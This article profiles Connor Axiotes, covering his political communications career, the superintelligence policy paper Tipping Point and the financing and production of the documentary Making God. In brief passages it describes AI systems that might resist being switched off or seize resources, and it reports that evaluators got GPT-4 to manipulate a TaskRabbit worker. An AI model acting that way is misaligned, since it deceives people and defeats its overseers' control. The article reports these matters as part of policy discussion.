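# Connor Axiotes: from Adam Smith Institute communications to the AI documentary "Making God"

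## Who is Connor Axiotes, and how did he come to work on AI risk?

Connor Axiotes is a British political communicator and the executive producer of *Making God*, an unreleased feature documentary about the race to build artificial general intelligence. Before the film, he worked in communications for Conservative politicians, for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, and for Conjecture, an AI safety company. He also co-wrote *Tipping Point*, a policy paper on superintelligence that the institute published in September 2023. Mike Narouei directs *Making God*, while Axiotes raises the money, arranges the production and conducts interviews. On Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, Axiotes says of his work, "I communicate risks from AI to the public."

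Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all such tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and an existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. The glossary to *Tipping Point* (Axiotes and Bolland, 2023) defines both AGI and superintelligence as systems that, at minimum, outperform people at every kind of task both can do. This sets a higher bar for AGI than the usual definition, which only requires AI to match people.

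The same glossary explains how a failure of alignment could become an existential risk. Some things, such as extra resources or not being switched off, help with almost any goal, so a capable system might pursue them without being asked. If it were much cleverer than its makers, they might be unable to stop it. Axiotes's writing and film work on AI start from that worry.

### Career

Most public information about Axiotes's career comes from short biographies he published himself, and they do not quite match. According to the author note in Axiotes and Bolland, he was a senior communications officer for "a member of Parliament" before he worked at the Adam Smith Institute. His undated biography on Manifund gives the same job title but lists the employer as "a Transport Minister". In a fundraising pitch for the film on the discussion site LessWrong, Axiotes (2025) called himself a former senior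 communications adviser to "a UK Cabinet Minister" and said he had made videos and dealt with senior journalists and television channels.

All three descriptions could fit one person. The Transport Secretary, who runs the department, sits in the cabinet and is normally an MP. Junior transport ministers usually sit outside the cabinet, but one could have joined it later. Axiotes may also have worked for more than one politician. None of the biographies gives a name or the years, so the minister's identity remains unclear.

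The prime ministerial campaign is almost as hard to identify, because Axiotes named neither the candidate nor the year. The Manifund biography lists him on "the UK Prime Minister's campaign team", and the 2025 pitch mentions the campaign separately from a general election. That wording fits a contest for the leadership of the governing party, whose winner would become prime minister without a national vote. The Conservatives held two such contests in 2022.

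Axiotes next worked at the Adam Smith Institute, which describes itself in Smart Thinking's *Adam Smith Institute* as an independent and non-partisan body that promotes "free markets and a free society" through research, publishing and work with the media. It also aims to "help shift the climate of opinion", which would be a large part of a communications director's job. The Manifund biography gives Axiotes two titles at the institute, Director of Communications and Lead on Resilience and Risk. It lists them side by side, so the second may have been an addition to the first job or a later promotion. He had left the staff by September 2023, when the author note in *Tipping Point* described him as the institute's former communications director.

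By then he was Strategic Communications lead at Conjecture. The author note calls it the largest AI safety company in the UK, though that is an employee's description of his own firm. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, was already arguing in public that AI could be an existential risk in the near term. In June 2023 Leahy was the guest on *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast. It covered whether people could simply turn off an AI that got out of control, how well anyone understands what happens inside a neural network, and cognitive emulation ("CoEm"), Conjecture's plan to build systems that reason in humanlike steps and stay within human limits. The company's technical programme was based on the danger Axiotes was writing about. In the 2025 pitch, Axiotes said his posts on X drew millions of impressions during his time at Conjecture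 and the institute.

He then returned to party politics. According to the 2025 pitch, Axiotes worked in the 2024 general election as part of "the then Prime Minister's operations team". The pitch also refers to a picture of him working for the Prime Minister "in a media capacity" that year. The Prime Minister was Rishi Sunak, whose Conservatives lost the election on 4 July. The pitch leaves out how long Axiotes had stayed at Conjecture and whether he left for the campaign or earlier.

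The evidence that Axiotes spent time at Apart Research, a non-profit that runs AI safety research projects and hackathons, is even thinner. In a comment replying to a supporter on Manifund in late 2026, he recalled that the two of them were always talking about *Making God* "when we were at Apart Research". He gave no dates and did not say whether he was an employee, a contractor or something looser. He counts the film's pre-production from March 2024, so the conversations probably took place that year or later. Filming began in March 2025, and he and Narouei have since set up a production company, Tail End Films.

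All three biographies omit his education. The author note in *Tipping Point* gives his co-author's Oxford college and degree course but lists only jobs for Axiotes.

The biographies also list no job for Axiotes at ControlAI, a campaign group that presses governments for binding rules on the most powerful AI. In a brief on UK policy, ControlAI proposes requiring developers to get a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and to show how they would shut down a system whose risks proved unacceptable. The group's connection with the film is Narouei, a former creative director at ControlAI.

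### From aid and institutions to AI

The earliest signs of Axiotes's interest in AI are on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Its older causes include foreign aid, but many members now think the most urgent is a newer one, preventing a catastrophe from AI.

Axiotes seems to have come to AI risk through the older cause of overseas aid. In one comment he noted that Andrew Mitchell, the "new UK Development Minister", wanted to restore British aid to 0.7 per cent of national income and had criticised Sunak's cut from the back benches. He hoped that Mitchell's promotion to the cabinet was an indirect commitment to reverse it. Sunak appointed Mitchell in October 2022, so the comment must date from that autumn or soon after. Axiotes was writing as a Westminster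 insider about what a promotion might signal, and he did not mention AI.

In other comments, Axiotes complained that the effective altruism movement cared about better decision-making inside institutions but "talks less about improving institutions" themselves, and that it made only marginal changes to existing rules. He then recommended a white paper's proposals for institutional reform "in anticipation of something like AGI deployment", treating AI as a reason to hurry a reform he already wanted. He was evidently still new to the AI world. He introduced himself as someone who worked in "Politics and Economic Policy here in London", said he was about to visit San Francisco for the first time, and asked whom he should meet. He also asked for tips on his first EA Global, the movement's conference, in the Bay Area.

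The comment that looks most like a forerunner of the film was a reply to another user. On 10 January 2023 Jordan Arel asked which films or books about an AI takeover would scare him into taking AI seriously. Arel explained that he accepted the argument intellectually but had never found the danger intuitive, and wanted to be able to picture it. People suggested *Ex Machina*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and an episode of *Black Mirror*, among others. Axiotes drew a different lesson from the list:

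> "we probably need more material? If we want to 'scare people' about AI"

He added that YouTube and blogs had plenty of dense technical content, but too little that would make people gasp at what an AI might do. His comment cannot predate Arel's question. It probably dates from early 2023, because it falls between the remark about Mitchell and the questions about San Francisco on his forum profile, which appears to run from newest to oldest.

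The comment is limited evidence of what Axiotes later planned for the film. It is only a few lines long and doesn't propose a film. The phrase about scaring people echoes Arel's own question, and Axiotes put it in inverted commas. In the 2025 pitch, he promised an "objective and truth-seeking approach" that would ask whether people should be worried or optimistic. He did keep his earlier view that the technical case already existed but the general public had nothing to watch, and the pitch describes a film for people with little technical knowledge.

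At about the same time, Axiotes was thinking about a much smaller audience: legislators and their closest advisers. Another user's write-up had recommended building relationships with leading AI researchers and organisations before any crisis. Axiotes responded by asking whether the AI companies had neglected this, and he cared most about their direct ties to legislators and those advisers. He argued that if AI development became frightening, a company that already had a good relationship with the government would be better placed to ask it for safety measures. He thought OpenAI was arguably the best connected, wondered whether it was the right company to have that influence, and urged companies more interested in safety to start making their own contacts. This is a natural view for a former ministerial press officer, but it assumes that companies would use their access to ask for more safety,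 when they could just as easily ask for less regulation.

In 2023 Axiotes's newsletter, *Rules of the Game*, turned increasingly to AI. In March he published "Unaligned AI: a nuclear blast without the shell", which presented AI safety work as the only way to reach "a world of abundance". In the subtitle he conceded that Elon Musk "might be (somewhat) right", probably a reference to an open letter Musk had signed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had released the letter eight days earlier, asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. In May Axiotes wrote about a basic income as a remedy if superhuman systems priced people out of work, and in June he argued that outside auditors should monitor AI models. He included both ideas in *Tipping Point*, which he announced to his readers on 29 September.

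In the paper's introduction, Axiotes and Bolland explained how an interest in audits and a basic income fits with the views of a free-market think tank. They wrote that the institute welcomed new technology by default because it generally makes people richer, and they estimated that nearly 99 per cent of AI models do no harm. They made an exception for superintelligence because it might have goals of its own and act on them, and because the engineers who build large language models do not understand well how they work inside. They also thought research effort was badly unbalanced, with tens of thousands of researchers making AI more capable and fewer than 300 working directly on safety, though these were rough figures for 2023 and they called the comparison crude. It is consistent to be permissive about nearly all AI and strict about a small part of it.

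In January 2024 Axiotes used his newsletter to ask whether the British government's plans for using powerful AI were safe. On 6 February he asked whether the light-touch regulation that ministers had just chosen would keep Britain flexible or stop it protecting itself. Five months later he was working for the prime minister in an election campaign. His post of 24 February, "OpenAI's Politics", was the last for thirteen months. He returned to the newsletter in March 2025 to announce that *Making God* had begun shooting. Every post from then up to June was about the film, except one on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who seemed to have become less supportive of AI regulation.

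In 2023 Axiotes had wanted AI companies to get closer to legislators. By the pitch of April 2025, he wanted to reach the public directly, so that people "might take political or social action before the arrival of AGI". He still held that AGI could change the world for the better if it was developed and regulated properly, but he judged that the leading companies were putting capabilities ahead of safety and that international cooperation on AI seemed to be breaking down. He also thought technical work on alignment was looking less likely to succeed in time.

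## What did he propose for governing superintelligence?

Axiotes set out his policy ideas in *Tipping Point*, a paper he wrote with Eddie Bolland, a former research assistant at the Adam Smith Institute. It came out on 27 September 2023, five weeks before the British government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Some of its eleven groups of recommendations are typical of the institute: lower corporation tax, more building on the green belt, and cheaper visas for talented graduates. The others deal with AI, which Axiotes and Bolland thought might end civilisation.

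### Why superintelligence needed its own rules

Axiotes and Bolland began with the gains, stating in their summary that even AI short of superintelligence could "spur annual economic growth by 30%", a figure from a 2021 report by Tom Davidson for the funder Open Philanthropy. In the body of the paper they call this the "more optimistic estimate" and make it conditional on people managing to build AI that is controllable and benevolent. Their conservative estimate, from Goldman Sachs, is a one-off 7 per cent rise in the size of the world economy, which is hard to compare with a yearly rate. The only measured result in the passage is a much more modest one, from a working paper that found workers with access to a language model resolved 14 per cent more issues an hour on average. The 30 per cent figure shows how much Axiotes and Bolland thought was at stake, but it's weak evidence of what Britain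 would gain.

They then explained why this technology differs from the printing press or the nuclear bomb. Besides pursuing its own goals, a superintelligence might rewrite its code and design better hardware, growing more capable each time, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. Axiotes and Bolland illustrated the danger with an AI whose makers ask it for as many pins as possible. It turns the Earth's resources into pins and removes humanity as an obstacle. They say the AI does not understand that this will make the planet uninhabitable, which is odd for something cleverer than any person. The argument works better without that claim, because a system could understand the consequences and still have no reason to avoid them.

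The paper counts fewer than 300 safety researchers, which was meant to show that hardly anyone was working on the problem. It later gives a figure of 100,000 capabilities researchers, which would make the safety researchers 0.3 per cent of the field. But the same passage puts safety at 2 per cent of all AI research. Researchers outside the 300 may have written much of that safety research.

A free-market think tank also needs an economic reason for the government to step in. Axiotes and Bolland quoted the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, who argued that markets will do too little to reduce the risk of extinction, just as they supply too few street lamps, because everyone benefits no matter who pays. Competition makes this worse, since a company that slows down to do safety work may lose ground to one that doesn't.

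### Computing power and prizes

The most detailed proposal was a British Compute Reserve. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and Axiotes and Bolland thought Britain had far too little of it. They put the national stock at 1,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, and wrote that GPT-4 had used 25 times as much. (Another of their comparisons is out by a factor of ten. On their own figures, GPT-4 took about 11,600 times as much computation as DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, where they give 1,158.)

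The government would sign long contracts with several competing cloud companies, a commitment that Axiotes and Bolland expected to secure a discount of over 70 per cent. It would spend £1 billion over five years, rising to £10 billion if demand was high enough. The Cabinet Office would resell the computing time at the discounted price, with AI safety research among the priorities and the largest subsidies going to non-profits that work on safety. If departments bought too little, private companies could buy the rest. Axiotes and Bolland preferred this to state-owned machines because, they wrote, the government is "not good at establishing and managing data centres". But a long contract could leave taxpayers paying for old chips that would be hard to resell once newer ones arrived.

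British policy has since put more weight on public computing. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, written for the government by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford and published in January 2025, included a twentyfold expansion by 2030 of the publicly funded computing available to AI researchers. Pinsent Masons reported in *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach* that the government had endorsed all 50 of the plan's recommendations. The expansion and the reserve have overlapping aims, but complaints about a shortage of compute were common by 2023 and had already appeared in the government's own review.

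Axiotes and Bolland also wanted "Great British AI Prizes" for progress on open safety questions, such as how to stop models making things up or how to work out what happens inside them. They listed the idea under government investment but suggested that private donors could provide the first money. They did not specify the prize amounts or the judges. A prize pays only after the work is done, so it would mostly suit researchers who already had funding and compute.

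### Monitoring, audits and private regulators

Under the monitoring system, the developer of a large model would report before training how much compute it planned to use and how capable it expected the model to be, judging from smaller models. During training, the developer would report any big change of plan and any alarming test result. It would submit full capability tests before release and keep reporting new dangers afterwards. Axiotes and Bolland took this timetable from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and suggested that the government's new Frontier AI Taskforce could run the system. They also favoured requiring advance approval for certain high-risk training runs.

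Outside auditors would then check the developers' claims, and audits would be mandatory for the largest or riskiest training runs. This was based on the work of ARC Evals, a group that OpenAI and Anthropic had invited to test their systems for dangerous abilities. Its testers got GPT-4 to manipulate a person into doing a task for it through TaskRabbit, a site for hiring odd-job workers. But they had an older version of GPT-4 and only some of the data they needed, so Axiotes and Bolland wanted auditors to have "complete and unfettered access".

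Axiotes and Bolland took the companies' cooperation with ARC Evals as a sign that the leading labs would accept audits. That is optimistic, since a company that volunteers for a test can limit what the tester sees. James W. Phillips, writing in the *Spectator* that October, judged that AI firms "are not keen on proper outside regulation" and would rather evaluate themselves. The government turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, does some of the work that Axiotes and Bolland described, but it tests leading companies' models by agreement, without the compulsion they wanted.

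Axiotes and Bolland's most distinctively free-market idea was the regulatory market, which they took from a 2020 paper by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield and called "a market solution for a market externality." The government would set the outcomes, such as a standard of safety or transparency. Private regulators would compete to find the best ways to achieve them, and the government would license and supervise the winners. Axiotes and Bolland hoped this would attract people with technical skills and produce rules that kept up with the technology.

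They didn't say who would pay the private regulators or whether an AI company could choose its own. If it could, regulators might compete by being lenient. Government officials would then have to notice the leniency, but the market was proposed because officials knew too little about AI.

### Can a permissive regime have compulsory audits?

In their summary, Axiotes and Bolland asked for both an "innovation friendly permissive regulatory regime" and audits of the largest systems. They reconciled the two mainly by limiting the heavy checks to a handful of training runs. Most researchers and small firms that wanted to use large models would likewise face only monitoring, but the government could refuse access if the risks outweighed the benefits. Axiotes and Bolland also thought safety was good for business, since a disaster would waste the technology's potential. They gave the European Union's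 AI Act as their example of regulation going too far, citing an estimate that it would cost €31 billion over five years.

Narrowing the rules to certain companies works only if companies know whether they are covered, but Axiotes and Bolland set no threshold of compute or capability for an audit. They also set no penalty for failing one. They called the monitoring "unobtrusive", but the regime would be strict for the companies it covered. It would require access to their data, algorithms and compute, and requiring permission for some training runs amounts to licensing. Their claim that "we can have our cake and eat it" is true for most of the industry only if the rules stay as narrow as they imagined.

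### Agreements between countries

Because a dangerous system could come from anywhere, Axiotes and Bolland wanted Britain to lead in creating an International Agency for AI, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would enforce monitoring and audits in its member states, set safety standards, support research and plan for emergencies. They insisted on including strategic rivals as well as allies. Bolland explained why in his own article, *AI has officially entered the zeitgeist*, writing that if a misaligned AGI appears in Britain, America or China, there will be "no gains to claim" for anyone.

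The agency could bind only the countries that joined, and Axiotes and Bolland quoted a passage on public goods according to which even one country outside the rules could cause severe problems. They relied on a study of nuclear verification which found that most of the difficulties had been overcome before. It also called for work on secure and affordable ways to check AI hardware, so some of the inspectors' tools still had to be invented. OpenAI's leaders had already suggested something similar to the agency in May 2023, and *The Times* reported in June that Sunak was considering the idea. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks but created no inspectorate.

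The nuclear proposal was narrower. Axiotes and Bolland wanted the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to promise to keep AI out of nuclear weapons facilities and early-warning systems, whatever the military advantage. The same five had declared in January 2022 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Axiotes and Bolland gave the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer warning of five American missiles was false. His story supports leaving a person in charge more clearly than it supports banning AI from early warning altogether, since a better system might not have raised the alarm. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, the leaders of two of the five powers, made a more limited commitment that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

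### Paying people if the jobs go

Axiotes and Bolland noted that people had predicted that inventions from the textile machine to the internet would cause mass unemployment, but new jobs had always appeared. They thought AI might be different because it could replace mental as well as physical work. They asked the government for a white paper on two remedies: a universal basic income, which pays everyone the same sum, and a negative income tax, which pays people who earn less than a set level and shrinks as their earnings rise. They wanted large local trials of the negative income tax and a smaller trial of the basic income. They suggested considering the negative income tax if unemployment reached about 10 per cent, a number they admitted was arbitrary.

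They wrote that Britain's first basic income trial was only announced in June 2023, with 30 recipients, but the Welsh government had started paying a basic income to young people leaving care in July 2022. A local trial can show whether people work less when they receive the money, but not how a country would fund the payments if much of its workforce and tax base had gone.

### The free-market case against

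Other free-market thinkers rejected the premise. Matthew Lesh, of the Institute of Economic Affairs, published *Let's be honest, we shouldn't take those predicting the AI doomsday too seriously* in City A.M. the week that AI company chiefs signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. Lesh saw few plausible ways for a computer system to end humanity and wanted ministers to enforce existing laws. He opposed Microsoft's proposed licensing scheme, which included advance notice of new models, outside testing and monitoring, predicting that it would delay useful products for months or years. He also expected it to protect the big companies, which could afford the paperwork and would develop close ties with the regulator.

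Lesh was writing almost four months before *Tipping Point* appeared, but Microsoft's scheme looks a lot like the one Axiotes and Bolland proposed. Their focus on the largest training runs would spare most start-ups, though not one trying to catch up with OpenAI. Lesh gave little argument for his view of the extinction risk. In October, responding to a speech by Sunak, he said that safety measures should tackle "specific problems as they arise", according to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *AI overregulation risks human progress* (2023). That is sensible for faults that people can correct afterwards, but it offers no protection against a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. The dispute is therefore about how likely such a catastrophe is.

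Matthew Feeney, then head of technology at the Centre for Policy Studies, another free-market think tank, took up that point in *There's more to AI than "killing all humans"* (2023), an article for the website CapX that the Property Chronicle republished. He invented two people who could both sign the extinction statement. Pessimistic Peter wants AI licensing and long prison sentences for underground research. Cautious Catherine thinks extinction is unlikely but wants regular government audits of AI labs. Because they support such different policies, Feeney concluded that readers could learn very little from the statement. He asked anyone worried about extinction to describe the threat, say how likely it was and estimate the cost of preventing it.

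*Tipping Point* passes only part of that test. Axiotes and Bolland described the threat at length. To show how likely it was, they cited Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe this century, but that estimate covers every cause, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war. They gave costs for the compute reserve and for a new government structure to manage extreme risks (about £8.26 million), but not for the monitoring or the audits. However, Cautious Catherine shows that someone can doubt the doomsday story and still want audits.

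Axiotes and Feeney debated on CapX's podcast while Axiotes was still at the Adam Smith Institute. The notes to the episode, *The big AI debate*, describe the choice between "doomers" and utopians as a false one. One of the two men (the notes don't identify which) remarked that talking about "AI policy" is about as useful as talking about "electricity policy". Feeney developed his own view in *Regulating artificial intelligence* (2023), published about two weeks after *Tipping Point*. His report looked for ways to support safe use of AI without stifling innovation.

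British law has so far stayed closer to what Lesh wanted. Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Bird & Bird, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*), a narrow target much like the one in *Tipping Point*. But the government's programme for the new parliamentary session, set out in May 2026, had no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). It did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, would let businesses test new AI products under a temporary relaxation of existing rules.

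## How has "Making God" been made and paid for?

Mike Narouei directs *Making God*, and Axiotes is its executive producer and interviewer. They began pre-production in March 2024, six months after *Tipping Point* came out, and were still working on the film in November 2026. Most of the public information about the production comes from the updates and answers they posted for donors on Manifund.

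### Narouei's earlier work

At ControlAI, Narouei directed short films about AI risk that drew more than 60 million views in nine months, according to Axiotes's (2025) pitch, *Creating 'Making God'*. One of them, *Your Identity Isn't Yours*, drew 32 million views and other interactions.

Michaël Rubens Trazzi, a filmmaker who had worked with Narouei, asked how much of that audience came from advertising. Narouei replied on the project's second fundraising page, Manifund's *Making God's Post-Production*, that roughly half did. He added that the campaign had led to more than 3,000 letters to British MPs and coverage on ITV News. The letters are better evidence of the campaign's effect than views, which can be bought, because someone had to decide to write each one.

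Trazzi also queried two of Narouei's credits. The pitch listed Narouei as artistic director of Trazzi's own documentary about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, but he had mostly done its motion graphics and editing, with about ten days of art direction. The second fundraising page credited him with directing "long-form documentaries", though he had directed none before *Making God*. Narouei said an AI model they had used to edit the page had introduced the error. His experience was in campaign videos, commercials and animation. Chris Akin, who worked with him on an animated explainer for the safety group Apollo Research, called his work excellent given the tight deadlines and difficult subject.

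Axiotes had also posted the pitch on the Effective Altruism Forum as ConnorA, in *Creating 'Making God'*. A staff member of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, replied that the fund had discussed it a good deal. Speaking for himself, he found the plan exciting and "probably pretty promising". But he thought that a misleading documentary would be slightly harmful, and that some campaigns by the team's former employers, ControlAI among them, had seemed "low integrity", including work on deepfakes (AI-made fakes of real people). He didn't know whether Narouei or Axiotes had taken part in them. Axiotes answered that the two of them communicated differently from their old employers, though he thought ControlAI and Conjecture had done good work on the whole. He wrote that the film would cover both job losses and AI-assisted bioweapons without treating them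 as the same kind of danger.

### Filming in California

Private donors covered the pre-production costs of about $38,000. The money paid for a camera, lights and sound equipment, flights to San Francisco, the first month's accommodation there and two months' wages for each man. They seem to have worked on the film part-time, since each received only two months' wages over a year, and Axiotes spent some of 2024 on Sunak's election campaign.

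Filming began in California in March 2025. Narouei was the whole crew, while Axiotes asked the questions. They wanted a "proof of concept" that would persuade funders to pay for a proper team, and by 14 April they had filmed five interviews:

- Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on philanthropy and non-profits at the University of California, Los Angeles, talked about OpenAI's history as a non-profit, its board's firing of Sam Altman and Anthropic's legal structure.
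- Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar at the same centre, discussed the missions written into non-profits' founding documents and how to value a non-profit AI laboratory.
- Eli Lifland, a forecaster who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, explained large language models and the history of deep learning. He also talked about the races between AI companies and between the United States and China.
- Heather-Rose, who handles government affairs in Los Angeles for the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, spoke about deepfakes, job losses and her efforts to educate members of Congress.
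- Holly Elmore, the head of Pause AI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, spoke during a leafleting session in a San Francisco park. Axiotes noted that most passers-by "smiled and carried on with their day".

Two of the five were experts on non-profit law, so the early material leaned heavily towards OpenAI. Axiotes acknowledged this and promised that later interviews would cover other companies. He also wrote that Chan Loui's three appearances on the 80,000 Hours podcast had received millions of views. Trazzi found only one or two thousand views for her episodes, although he may have been looking at a single platform.

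The April budget was £226,500 ($293,046) for three months of filming. The largest item was £87,000 for a crew, followed by £41,000 for equipment, £30,000 for accommodation and £13,500 for travel. Narouei and Axiotes would receive £15,000 each, and £25,000 was for insurance, legal advice and anything unforeseen. Editing and music would cost extra.

### The Gary Marcus shoot

The first interview with a full crew was in New York, with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising the claims made for current AI. Axiotes announced it in May 2025 and mentioned nine or ten people on set. Trazzi replied by asking what it had cost and how many more interviews they could afford at that rate.

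Axiotes replied that the Marcus interview had cost just over $17,000. He and Narouei had less than a week to arrange it, fly from San Francisco and hire local people. Marcus had no office in New York, so they had to rent somewhere to film, and took an expensive flat in case they needed to house crew or shoot extra footage there. They used four cameras. Axiotes said that a Netflix shoot usually costs at least $20,000 and that he would pay that much again for an interview that looked so cinematic. He didn't estimate how many more interviews they could afford, but said they had just raised another $50,000 privately and still needed a lot more.

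The shoot cost about a sixth of what they had spent since filming began, and it was for one of seven expert interviews. But it was not extravagant by the standards of their April budget, which averaged about $16,000 a day over 18 shooting days, including wages and living costs. The New York crew worked for two days. Austin Chen, who had approved the project for Manifund, thanked Axiotes for being so open about the finances.

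### How the budget grew

Later that May, Axiotes published accounts for the previous twelve months. The film had raised £105,242 (about $139,900), just under a third of it through Manifund and the rest privately. He and Narouei had spent about $140,700, so they had used up all the money. Axiotes estimated that this had paid for a third of the film.

He thought they needed about $500,000 more: $150,000 to finish filming and $351,000 for post-production, including editing, sound, music and graphics. Marketing might add $100,000. The post-production items he listed add up to only 251,000, and he gave no currency for them. If he meant pounds, that would explain most of the difference.

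By July they were back in London with 10 to 12 interviews still to film and a funding gap of just over $150,000. In the autumn they opened the second appeal, for $327,500, to pay for post-production. The largest item was $130,000 for a studio to handle the editing, sound and colour. They also budgeted $50,000 to license news reports and podcasts, and $40,000 for stock footage of places they could not film, such as data centres.

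Trazzi wanted the film to succeed but thought these prices were high. More than a quarter of the appeal was for footage other people had shot, and another $40,000 was a reserve for unexpected costs. He calculated that the whole film would cost at least $730,000. Judging by a 2023 survey of 74 British documentary-makers, that would put it in roughly the top tenth by budget.

Narouei replied on Manifund that the total was in fact $1.4 million, including a festival and sales campaign. They had received $350,000, and investors had promised another $400,000. They had spent roughly $300,000, including $70,000 on salaries for the two of them since March, and had deferred another $40,000 in pay. He said a version to show only at festivals needed at least $730,000. An international release would cost more because it needed worldwide rights to music and archive footage.

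That is a reasonable explanation for some of the increase, but it doesn't quite fit what Axiotes told donors in May. He said then that another $500,000 would be "cheap by Netflix-level documentary standards, but enough to hit that bar". With the money already spent, that implied a total of about $640,000 before marketing, a figure that more than doubled within months.

On 13 March 2026, Axiotes reported on Manifund's *Creating 'Making God'* page that the team had "raised or secured" about $1.6 million. This included commitments and finance from a co-producer as well as donations, so the team may not have received all of it yet. The total already exceeded the $1.4 million target, but he did not announce full financing until 15 July. The budget may have risen again in between, or some of the commitments may have taken months to confirm. Axiotes gave no final budget in either announcement.

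### Two companies and a co-producer

Axiotes and Narouei intend to use Tail End Films for a series of films about AI and other new technologies. They set up a second company, Making God Ltd, for this film alone. It owns the film's rights and signs the contracts with investors, so a streaming service can check one set of documents and buy the film without becoming involved in Tail End's other projects.

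The separate company also makes it easier to divide any proceeds. Under what Narouei called a standard arrangement, investors recover their money from the film's income and then take a share of any further income. Donors receive no share. Narouei and Axiotes invited large donors to become investors on the same terms, with a minimum of $10,000. People who had given less could not switch, although their money had paid for early work that made the film easier to sell to investors. If the film makes a profit, private investors will receive part of the benefit of those gifts.

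The March update also announced a co-production with Insight Film, a British company that Axiotes credited with two Netflix documentaries, *Scout's Honor* (2023) and *Apollo 13: Survival* (2024). The second is an "archive-led" retelling of the 1970 space accident, according to the British Council's *Apollo Thirteen* entry, and draws on mission recordings and old crew interviews. That experience should help with *Making God*'s archive material, a large cost in the 2025 appeal. Three senior producers from Insight joined the production, and Axiotes and Narouei hired an assistant producer and an experienced director of photography, so Narouei no longer had to do the camerawork alone.

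### Who is in the film?

Axiotes has announced some interviews before filming them. In April 2025 he listed upcoming interviews with Cristina Criddle of the *Financial Times*, the former Anthropic team lead David Duvenaud and the podcaster John Sherman. He was also in touch with Anthropic's press office about Jack Clark, whose idea of regulatory markets he had borrowed for *Tipping Point*. In July he announced that he had "secured" interviews with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

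According to the autumn appeal, those already filmed included Hinton, Marcus, Chan Loui, Elmore, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, whose growth estimate had appeared in *Tipping Point*. Bengio had yet to be filmed, and Axiotes and Narouei were negotiating with three others, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led *AI 2027*.

In a March 2026 update, Axiotes named Hinton, Marcus, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the actor and writer Stephen Fry, but not Bengio. Bengio may have dropped out, but Axiotes wrote that there were many more people he couldn't yet announce. His autumn list had also left out Aprill, Lifland and Heather-Rose, whom he had interviewed that spring. None of the people he has publicly confirmed filming was working at a leading AI company at the time, although he had hoped for laboratory employees and whistleblowers from the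 start.

As the cast grew, the film changed from a documentary about AI risk into what Axiotes called in March "a film about people power", concerned with how little say the public has over the technology. He described its style as accessible and darkly comic. Early clips had shown him and Narouei at work, which Trazzi found distracting. Narouei said those clips were for internal use and that he and Axiotes would appear in the finished film only where it made the story clearer or raised the stakes.

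### Where the film stands

The schedule has slipped by about a year. In autumn 2025 the plan was to finish filming by 31 October and post-production by January 2026. In the March update, the end of filming moved to May 2026, with editing over the summer. By 15 July the film was in post-production with Insight, and Axiotes was aiming for picture lock (when the sequence of shots is final) at the end of the year. He also told donors that the whole film would be finished by then.

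In November 2026 Axiotes said the film was in its final stages and would be finished early in 2027. He and Narouei had submitted it to several major 2027 festivals, which he did not name. In March he had called Sundance 2027 their "headline ambition". Sundance is held in January, so if the film were accepted, they would have very little time to finish it.

The trailer is out of date as well. Axiotes said in November that they hadn't made a new one because a streaming service that bought the film would have its marketing department cut one. He offered to show a prospective supporter newer material privately.

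Axiotes closed the film's Manifund page to donations in July and began asking for money to keep Tail End Films running into 2027. He had explained why in March. A buyer sometimes takes a second film with the first, so he wanted another project on AI risk ready when they came to sell *Making God*. The most likely candidates then were a fictional feature and perhaps a three-part documentary series. By November he described the company's next two projects as "designed to stand on their own", whether or not *Making God* finds a buyer.

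## Could the film change what the public does about AI?

Axiotes hopes that *Making God* will lead people to put pressure on governments before anyone builds AGI. In the April 2025 pitch, Axiotes described how the film was meant to do this. It would get into a major festival, and a streaming service such as Netflix, Amazon Prime or Apple TV+ would then buy it. A huge audience would watch it and gain a good understanding of the risks. When an important decision came up, some of those viewers would protest, contact their legislators or join a movement.

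He expected those decisions within two to five years, roughly between spring 2027 and spring 2030. He thought companies, diplomacy and technical research were all falling short, so he was counting on the public. His models included *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 film about climate change, and *Blackfish*, a 2013 film about killer whales held captive by the American marine park company SeaWorld.

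In his March 2026 update on the "people power" theme, Axiotes complained of "almost no democratic accountability" in AI development. That complaint gives viewers a reason to act even if they doubt that AI could kill everyone, since someone who only fears for their job may still want a say. But in both the pitch and the update, he named no law or policy for viewers to demand. He hoped they might "demand something better", which would give a legislator little to act on.

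### Festivals and a streaming sale

The pitch gave acceptance rates of 1 to 3 per cent for festivals such as Sundance, SXSW and Toronto. In March 2026 Axiotes named four targets: Sundance, IDFA in Amsterdam, Hot Docs in Toronto and Sheffield DocFest. If those rates apply to all four and the festivals decide independently, the film would have about a 4 to 11 per cent chance of being accepted by at least one.

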